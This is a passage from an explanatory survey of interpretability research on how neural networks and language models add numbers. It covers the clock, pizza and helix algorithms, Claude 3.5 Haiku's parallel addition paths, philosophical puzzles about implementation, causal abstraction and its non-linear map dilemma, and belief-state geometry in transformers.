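Finally, it scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise. Later researchers named this procedure the clock.

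One circle is not enough in practice, because with 113 points on it, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it on the circle score 0.998. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which arrange the numbers in five different orders. If the five scores have equal weight, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is one too high totals about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on new questions fell to about a fifth of its previous value, so the unexplained 5% does not seem to help the network.

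The account also explains why accuracy on new questions improved late and suddenly. The circles developed gradually while accuracy was still poor. The sudden improvement came later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* attributes which frequencies emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

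### Averaging vectors

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second procedure in similar networks. It starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average usually lies inside the circle, and the network computes which "slice" it falls into, so the procedure is called the pizza.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, with frequency 1. Neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 lies at 257.1°, at the point (−0.223, −0.975), and 4 lies at 205.7°, at (−0.901, −0.434). The clock multiplies these coordinates:

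cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

The result, (−0.223, 0.975), is the position of 2, at 102.9°.

The pizza takes the average, (−0.562, −0.704), which lies at 231.4°, halfway between the two inputs. Doubling this angle gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is again the position of 2. A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. If the average is (x, y), the new point is

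( |x| − |y| , (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 )

For 5 + 4 this is about (−0.14, 0.79), at an angle of 100°, and the nearest number is 2. (In real networks, Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this step.)

The averaged vector's length is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it depends on the difference between the inputs. The pizza multiplies all its scores by this length. These four sums all equal 2 modulo 7, but the pizza gives the right answer a different score each time, even if the doubling is exact:

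| Sum | Difference | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

The numbers 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish them, although their sums differ.

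Zhong and colleagues used this as a test by measuring how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, then dividing by its variation over all pairs. They call this ratio distance irrelevance, and it is near 0 if the score depends only on the difference. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input's vector. In the pizza only the average matters, so changing either vector has the same effect, whereas in the clock the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. They applied both tests to two networks that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with uniform attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight.

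| Measure | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of the two responses | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the first network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. The second network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two procedures predict different mistakes when part of the network is missing.

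It is also better evidence than a good fit. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the pizza network's scores, which might have seemed a good fit if nobody had tried the pizza formula, which explained 99%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar problem with artificial data, where each formula explained 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other. To rule out the pizza algorithm in its own networks, the paper added the pizza formula to the clock formula, which hardly improved the fit.

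Zhong and colleagues could shift networks from one procedure to the other by changing a number they call the attention rate. At 0 attention is uniform, at 1 it is ordinary, and values in between mix the two. Networks tended to use the pizza at low rates and the clock at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition. They suggest this is because the clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide because it scales information from one input by a weight that may depend on the other. When attention is uniform, the nonlinearity has to come from the ReLU units, which can easily compute absolute values. In wider networks, the switch to the clock happened at a higher rate.

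Many networks used neither procedure in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had clearly circular representations, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, if n is a product of numbers, no two of which share a common factor, the remainders after division by those numbers determine the remainder after division by n. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and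 4 when divided by 5 is 14.

A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. A unit with a given frequency responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle. Units with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the right answer gets the most combined support. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies only needs to grow logarithmically with n to give the right answer a clear lead. In clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, the number of frequencies they counted closely followed a logarithmic curve. When n was 66 (2 × 3 × 11), all three kinds of network tended to use frequencies for which the groups are exact.

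Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), and say that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock network and examined its units just after attention, where the two procedures should differ. The inputs to these units had almost the same geometry as in the pizza network, a filled disc rather than the circle expected of a clock. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, both kinds usually had units that responded most strongly when the two numbers being added were equal or nearly equal, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of the pizza. Neither of the earlier tests always separated networks with uniform attention from those with ordinary attention.

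This is good evidence against a pure clock, in which the attention layer finishes adding the angles, but weaker evidence against the account of Nanda and colleagues, who wrote that attention *and* the units after it compute the products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few first-layer units that partly responded to the angle of the sum, as in the clock, but only in networks with ordinary attention. Although the two earlier tests sometimes fail on single networks, the response test still gave clearly different average results for the two kinds of network.

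Whether these networks use "the same algorithm" depends on which steps have to match. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting nodes in a linked list or a queue. Their description correctly predicts how many frequencies both kinds of network learn. It omits the details needed to predict that one network, but not another, fails on inputs that are nearly opposite on its only remaining circle. Similarly, "swap numbers until the list is in order" describes all the sorting procedures in the first section, but it doesn't predict the order of the list if a power cut interrupts the sorting. Both descriptions can be right, but a claim that two networks share an algorithm is informative only if it specifies the intermediate values they are supposed to share.

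### 36 + 59 in a language model

A language model learns addition from text along with everything else. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing down any steps.

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. Single units in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a replacement for the layers of units between the attention layers. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something people can name. For a given prompt, the researchers graph which features influence which, adding error terms wherever the replacement and the original disagree. They then check the graph by suppressing or activating groups of features in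 the original model. For example, Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it answered Sacramento when they replaced the features for Texas with those for California.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main parallel paths. One works with rough sizes, where features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works with last digits, where features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which supports answers ending in 5. The paths then combine. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is almost certainly 95, since 85 and 105 are further from 92.

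When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph contains no such sequence of steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's abilities to explain addition and to do it come from different parts of its training. The model could learn to explain addition from explanations that people have written, but it had to find its own way to predict the right number in a single pass.

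The description is a correct method for adding two numbers, but it doesn't match what happened inside the model, so nobody could have found the two paths by asking the model. The mismatch might be smaller if the model wrote out the school method before answering, because it could then read the carried 1 from its own text.

This is one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, that they publish the successes, and that even in those cases they capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The replacement model also uses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. So the missing carry is a finding only about the part of the computation that the graph shows.

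Carrying may play a role in longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors in language models, reports work by Wen and colleagues on why answers to sums of around ten digits tend to be off by one. They trace these errors to an internal signal for the carry, which noise can push over the boundary between one digit and the next.

### Heuristics and helices

Two other studies of language models seem to disagree about how the models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined models from the Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J families and concluded that the models use narrow rules of thumb, or heuristics, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. A small share of the units performs most of the computation, and each of these units follows one such rule. For example, the researchers classified one unit as responding to results between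 4 and 6. Other units respond when one of the inputs lies in a certain range, or when the result has a certain remainder or pattern of digits.

A set of such heuristics can still single out an answer. For 36 + 59, one unit might boost all answers in the nineties, another all those that end in 5 and a third all odd numbers. Only 95 is in all three groups. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the units whose heuristics applied to a given sum. Accuracy fell more than when they switched off the same number of other important units. They conclude that the combined heuristics explain most of the models' accuracy.

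*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes a more orderly method. In three models of similar size, the internal state for a number lies close to a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. The state's position along the helix represents the number's size, and its position around several circles represents remainders, such as the last digit. In one model, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix description by replacing the model's internal state with the state predicted by the helix and checking how well this preserved the answer. In some layers, a helix with nine parameters did better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

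Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as compelling evidence that all three models use the clock algorithm. It is good evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix and use that representation. But the pizza algorithm also ends with a point at the angle of a + b, so a circular representation of the answer does not show how the model computed it. Showing that requires examining the units that combine two helices into one.

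Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and their results partly reconcile the two accounts. They studied ordinary sums and questions such as what month comes six months after August. To answer that question, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It does not move six places around a circle, as a network trained to add modulo 12 might, even though it represents the twelve months on one.

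The evidence for this comes from copying internal states between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, a state copied from a question about August into an ordinary sum usually produced 14, or sometimes 114. The model often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of these cases the copied state showed that it had computed the right sum, 30, and then converted it to the wrong month.

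The addition depends largely on 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units in the layer left accuracy at 86%. The 28 units form groups, one for each of the divisors 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each unit contributes a small vector, and the angle of a group's combined vector represents the remainder when the sum is divided by that group's number. For 18 + 4, the group for 10 gives a remainder of 2, which is the last digit of the answer, and the group for 20 also gives 2. The possible answers are then 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the groups for 50 and 100 help to choose 22.

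One of these units might look like a heuristic on its own. When the model answers questions about hours, for example, one unit multiplies a signal for whether the starting time is a multiple of 5 by a signal for whether the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. But the unit's output makes sense only as one of several vectors that together point to the right place on a circle. In this model, at least, the heuristics and the circles seem to be two descriptions of the same mechanism, one of the individual units and one of the group. On questions about hours, days and months, more than half of the 28 units had a separate signal for each input like this, though on ordinary sums both signals depended on both numbers. So the model has a way to multiply, as the clock requires, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that it follows the clock's identities.

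The periods also fit what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. A period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the largest periods track rough size. *Close enough?* describes an earlier study of a GPT-2 model trained on addition. In that model, attention mainly handled the remainders, while the other layers approximated the size. So several models seem to split addition into size and remainders, though not necessarily using the same parts of the network.

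*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that language models whose representations of numbers look alike can still differ fundamentally in how those representations function. In the paper's models trained from scratch on addition, whether circles appeared depended on how the vocabulary split up numbers. If each token holds three digits, adding long numbers requires sums modulo 1,000, and the model learns circles. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the optimiser.

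### How much these explanations cover

The explanations are most clearly useful for predicting errors. Two of Llama's 28 units deal only with whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, the model became more likely to answer with a neighbouring number of the wrong parity, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14. The group description predicts this, because without the odd-even signal the remaining circles represent neighbouring numbers in nearly the same way. No one could have predicted these mistakes from the model's 95% score on addition alone.

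Researchers can explain almost everything about the answers Nanda and colleagues' network gives, but that network only adds. McCracken and colleagues list basic questions that are still open about the task as a whole. One-layer networks that receive each number as a separate on-off input learn about n/2 frequencies, but adding a layer or a trainable representation of the numbers reduces this to a handful. Nobody knows why, and there is no theory of how many units each frequency needs.

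The account of Llama leaves out much more. The 28 units contain roughly 0.004% of the model's weights. When only these units remain in the layer, most of the lost accuracy is on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the list is missing some units with long periods. To make the model give a different sum by adjusting the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to exaggerate the change tenfold, so other parts of the model probably carry information about the sum too. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, the step where many of its mistakes about months arise. They also did not test subtraction or any other model.

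## Reading any algorithm into any network

A half-adder is an electrical circuit that adds two binary digits. Two switches set the digits and two lights show the sum. Suppose the green light stands for the ones digit and the red light for the twos digit. If someone swaps these meanings, the same circuit no longer adds:

| Switches | Light on | Reading with green as ones | Reading with green as twos |
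|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | green | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | red | 2 | 1 |

The wiring is the same in both cases, so whether the circuit adds depends partly on how people translate its physical states into numbers. Comparing the clock and pizza procedures also required a translation, from lists of activations to points on a circle. The half-adder has only two lights, so there are few ways to read it. When the translation is less restricted, people can read almost anything into almost any object, as philosophers found long before anyone looked for algorithms in neural networks.

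### A rock as a traffic light

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. He assumed that an object such as a rock, which is exposed to signals from its surroundings, is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose we observe a rock for six minutes and call its successive states r1 to r6. We can then write down a translation that makes it a traffic light with three states, and another that makes it a program that runs and halts:

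| Minute | State of the rock | As a traffic light | As a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | red | start |
| 2 | r2 | green | working |
| 3 | r3 | amber | done |
| 4 | r4 | red | done |
| 5 | r5 | green | done |
| 6 | r6 | amber | done |

In the first translation, "red" means "in state r1 or r4". The rock goes from red to green to amber and back to red, and every change follows from the laws of physics. John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program.

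Putnam used his argument against the theory that having a mind consists of running the right program. If rocks run every program, the theory can't explain why people have minds and rocks don't. Searle concluded that observers assign computation to physical systems, and that it is not a feature of the physical world.

Whoever wrote the table had to know the order of the lights already, and the table does not cover the seventh minute. So nobody could use the rock to find out what a traffic light will do next.

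### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions under other inputs. Suppose the traffic light changes colour every minute, as in the table, but also has a button for pedestrians that makes the next colour red, whatever the light is showing. The table covers only six minutes in which nobody pressed the button, so it gives no reason to think that the rock would have responded correctly to a press.

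This rules out the rock, but Chalmers recognised that it does not rule out enough. A device could have a dial for the starting colour and do nothing except record when people press the button. The starting colour and the record determine which colour the traffic light would be showing, so we can translate each combination of the two into a colour. Under this translation, all the device's transitions match the traffic light's, including those for inputs that never happened. With other translations, the same device implements every other automaton that has these inputs.

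If the automaton must also produce outputs, the device has to produce them too. But any device that produces those outputs and keeps a full record of its inputs would implement *every* automaton with the same outputs. By this standard, a machine that sorts lists and keeps a copy of the original list would be running all the sorting procedures in the first section at once.

Chalmers therefore described automata whose states have several components, and required a separate part of the object to implement each one. A single record that encodes everything does not meet this requirement. His reply leaves open how complicated the translation for each part may be, and what counts as a part. The second question is especially hard to answer for neural networks, which often spread one quantity over many units.

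### Swapping one value inside a network

Interpretability researchers have developed a similar test that they can carry out. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on matched parts of the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y₁ for whether the first pair matches and Y₂ for whether the second does, and it answers True if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

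Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to carry out this algorithm. In a simplified version, each shape is one number, 1 for a square and 2 for a triangle. If the shapes are a, b, c and d, the network has four ReLU units:

max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c)

The first two add up to p, the difference between the shapes in the first pair. The other two add up to q, the difference between the shapes in the second pair. The network answers False if the score |p − q| − 0.9(p + q) is positive, which happens only when exactly one pair matches.

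To test whether the first two units stand for Y₁, we run the network on one input, called the base, but replace the values of these units with those from a run on another input, called the source. This is an interchange intervention. We make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the answers:

| | Input | Four units | Score | Network's answer | Y₁ and Y₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
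| Base | △ △ △ □ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | False | true, false | False |
| Source | □ △ △ △ | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | False | false, true | False |
| Base with Y₁ from the source | | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1.8 | True | false, false | True |

The correct answer for both inputs is False, so someone who knew only the network's outputs would have no reason to expect True after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two answers agree. Geiger and colleagues used a program to check every permitted swap in their hand-built network, including more than half a million that replaced both variables, and found that the two answers always agreed.

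In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own dedicated units, so researchers use an alignment map to translate the network's internal state into new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and translate the state back. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, a network computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units store the inputs rotated by 20°, so (0, 1) becomes (0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (1.28, 0.60). The network outputs 1 only if the coordinates add up to 2 when rotated back.

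Suppose we want to replace x₁ in (0, 1) with its value from (1, 1). The result should be (1, 1), with output 1. Copying the first unit gives (1.28, 0.94). After rotating back, the coordinates add up to about 2.2, so the output is 0. If we rotate the states back *before* the swap, the output is 1, because the rotation recovers x₁, which neither unit represents on its own.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns one. An optimiser adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after the swaps match those of the proposed algorithm. The method therefore optimises for the same agreement that researchers then count as evidence, although they measure it on new examples.

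### If the map can be anything

The definition requires the map to be reversible, but it doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further limits, every algorithm for a task can be aligned with every network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
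- Different inputs produce different internal states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network always gives the right answer.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly satisfies the second one, if we ignore rounding.

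Suppose a layer has two coordinates after translation, one assigned to Y₁ and one left over. The proof constructs a map that assigns a different number to each state that an input can produce, and uses that number for both coordinates. The base above might become (17, 17) and the source (42, 42). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, and so determines the value of every variable in any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues note that an alignment fails if two inputs produce the same values in the matched part of the network but need different values of the variable. That can't happen here, because the map gives different inputs different numbers.

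Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which internal state it translates back to. The algorithm answers True after this swap, so we choose an unused state from which the network also answers True. Such a state always exists because the states that lead to a given answer fill a continuous region, while the inputs and swaps use only a list of separate points.

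The network contributes very little to this alignment, because the map contains all the algorithm's intermediate steps. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and produce the right answers, like Chalmers's device with its record of inputs.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting, and point out that it does not guarantee that an optimiser can find the map or that a learned map will work on new inputs. They therefore also ran experiments.

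### Aligning trained and untrained networks

In their first experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, with a list of four numbers in place of each shape. They compared three kinds of map. The first left the units unchanged, the second allowed rotations and reflections, and the third was a reversible neural network.

With linear maps (the second kind), the accuracy for Y₁ and Y₂ fell substantially in the third layer. Previous researchers had found the same pattern, which suggests that these variables are easier to find in the earlier layers. With the nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy.

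For one algorithm, which copies the first shape and leaves all the comparisons to the last step, accuracy stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps. According to the theorem, a suitable map exists if the assumptions hold, and Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same internal state among 1.28 million. But states that needed different treatment were often very close together. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full training set. So in practice, a map of limited size can't align every algorithm with every network.

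Sutter and colleagues also tested networks with a known algorithm. The task was to compute (A and B) or (B and C), which is equivalent to B and (A or C). An algorithm based on the first form has the intermediate variables "A and B" and "B and C", while one based on the second has "B" and "A or C". They trained one network to represent the first pair of variables in its second layer, and another to represent the second pair. Linear maps gave perfect accuracy for the algorithm each network was trained to use, and the other algorithm scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. Nonlinear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores, so those scores could not be used to identify the right one.

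Sutter and colleagues' most striking results come from four language models in the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million weights. They tested the models on indirect object identification, in which a model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. After full training, only the two largest models could do the task.

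With nonlinear maps, intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of all four sizes, whose weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training.

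A random model can't identify the indirect object, but its internal states still carry information about the text. The map itself was probably learning to recognise the order of the names and then choosing states that led the model to output the required name. Its training supports this explanation, because in the smallest random model the map's error stayed level for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, as error often does when a network learns a task.

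### Limiting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. With these, researchers identified the planted algorithm and rarely credited a language model with a skill it lacked. But a linear map can only find variables that the network stores linearly. Siegelmann and Sontag's hand-built recurrent network, for example, stores a stack of bits in one number. A linear map can only rescale that number, so swapping it exchanges the entire stack. Swapping only the second bit requires a nonlinear map that separates the number into its digits. The designers built the separate bits into the network's mechanism, but a researcher who used only linear maps on that unit would miss them.

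Trained networks may pose the same problem. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Csordás and colleagues found that some recurrent networks learn nonlinear representations of sequences. Linear maps can also give scores that are too high, since their intervention accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task.

A second possibility is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. As the largest Pythia model was trained, simpler and simpler maps could align it perfectly. A graph of accuracy against map complexity would therefore distinguish the trained model from the random one, even though the most complex map scores nearly 100% on both. Researchers had already tried this with probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal states. They measured how accuracy increased with a probe's complexity, or tested whether the probe could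 learn arbitrary labels just as well.

These methods did not provide a way to weigh accuracy against complexity. If one algorithm fits a network with 95% accuracy under a rotation, and another fits it with 100% accuracy under an eight-layer map, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant features are stored linearly.

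The third reply is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. In the main experiment with language models, the test sentences were new but used names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with names that were not in the training sentences, they could no longer align the random model. The trained model still reached 100% with a nonlinear map and did reasonably well with a linear one. This suggests that the random model's map had learned something about particular names, while the trained model's map relied on a distinction the model makes for any name.

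This test seems the most promising of the three, because it doesn't require a guess about how the network stores information. But the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in some way that matters for the algorithm. The maps for hierarchical equality were also tested on new inputs, drawn in the same way as the training inputs, and still scored over 80% on random networks. The experiment with new names also only distinguished a trained model from a random one, which is easier than distinguishing between two algorithms that a trained model might be using.

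### Several explanations for one network

Even a strict limit on the map may leave more than one explanation of the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

Some alternative descriptions of a network are harmless. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, Y₁ could also mean that the first pair *differs*, if Y₂ changes its meaning too. The answer still depends on whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal, so no swap can distinguish the two versions, just as nothing in the half-adder determines what the green light means. An algorithm that computes only Y₁ and does the rest in one step also fits this network, but it is a less detailed version of the same description. Rival descriptions are a problem if they give different predictions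 for an untested input or a new intervention. Researchers can then run that test, provided they keep their existing maps instead of fitting new ones to the result.

Another criticism applies even to linear maps. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap may change a model's answer by activating a parallel pathway instead of changing the variable that researchers meant to control. Wu and colleagues, who include several developers of causal abstraction, replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and depend on the definition of causality used. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends causal abstraction as an account of what it is to implement a computation, and argues that the old puzzles about implementation are best studied in terms of generalisation and prediction. The results for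 new names fit that argument well.

### What the translation may do

Proofs of universality also rely on translations, which Grabmayer's definition requires to be computable. This requirement is enough to support a claim about what a class can compute, because a computable translation can't make an uncomputable function computable.

The same limit is far too weak for a claim about mechanism. The maps that aligned random language models were ordinary neural networks, and therefore computable, but they could apparently determine the order of the names on their own. If a map is allowed to do the task itself, an alignment shows only that the map can do it, as with a rock that somebody has labelled as a traffic light.

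The statement "this network runs that algorithm" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which translations are allowed. In one of their definitions, Sutter and colleagues call an algorithm an abstraction of a network only *relative to* a chosen family of maps. If all reversible maps are allowed and the paper's assumptions hold, the claim is true of every algorithm for the task. The claim can be false when the family is narrow and chosen before the test, and it was false for the rival of each planted algorithm.

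## A theory that predicts internal states: belief states in transformers

Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a network usually have to guess the algorithm first. Computational mechanics, the framework behind the particle analysis of cellular automata, offers a less arbitrary starting point by deriving, from the source of the data, which states a good predictor has to tell apart. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so the theory should apply to them, and since 2024 researchers have tested it on transformers.

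### The least memory a predictor needs

James Crutchfield and others developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It groups together pasts that give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. Suppose a source emits 0s and 1s with equal probability, except that it always emits a 0 after a 1. All pasts that end in 0 then form one group, and all pasts that end in 1 form another. A predictor only has to remember which group the past belongs to. Merging the two groups would make its predictions worse, and remembering more would not improve them. Crutchfield calls the groups causal states. Together with the transitions between them, they form the smallest machine that predicts as well as one that remembers the entire past.

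The groups are harder to find when the source has hidden states. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few states and emits symbols that depend on them. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best they can do is keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far.

For example, take a source with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. It then emits a symbol: *a* with probability 0.8 if it is now in A, and *b* with probability 0.8 if it is now in B. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and receives *aab* updates the belief like this:

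| Symbol | Probability of A after the move | A, and this symbol | B, and this symbol | New belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.4/0.5 = 0.80 |
| *a* | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.592 | 0.052 | 0.592/0.644 = 0.92 |
| *b* | 0.835 | 0.167 | 0.132 | 0.167/0.299 = 0.56 |

In general, if η is the row of current probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the source moves from state i to state j and emits x, the new belief is

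η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

After *bab*, the belief in A is only 0.25, although *bab* and *aab* end in the same two symbols. Longer sequences keep producing new beliefs, so a source with two states can require a predictor with infinitely many states.

### A fractal derived in advance

A belief about two hidden states is a point on a line, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05, then emits the letter for its current state with probability 0.85. The researchers calculated and plotted the belief for every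 possible sequence, and the points form a fractal of triangles within triangles.

They then trained a small transformer, with four layers and a context of ten tokens, to predict the next letter. It received only the letters. After training, they recorded the 64 numbers that make up its internal state just before the step that turns them into a prediction, and did this for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these numbers that best matched the calculated beliefs, and the resulting picture closely resembled the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point lay roughly 0.02 from its predicted place in a triangle with sides about 1.4 long.

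A regression with 64 input variables might fit almost anything, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The error was similar when they fitted the regression on 20% of the network's inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did.

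One weakness of Mess3 as a test is that its next-letter probabilities determine the belief exactly, and the network has to compute those probabilities anyway. A better test needs different beliefs that give the same next-symbol probabilities. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. After 01, the next symbol is the random bit. After 10, either the 0 was the random bit and a 0 comes next, or the 1 was the random bit and a 1 comes next. So after either pair, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But after 01, the symbol after next is certain to be 0, and after 10 it isn't. A predictor that discarded this difference would do worse one step later.

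The actual test used a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this source can reach 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the beliefs explained 95% of the variance in distances between the corresponding points recovered from the network, while distances between next-symbol probabilities explained 31%. So the network retained more than the next prediction required. The regression recovered the whole arrangement only from all the layers together. This fits the theory, because the last layer has to keep only the distinctions that affect the next symbol.

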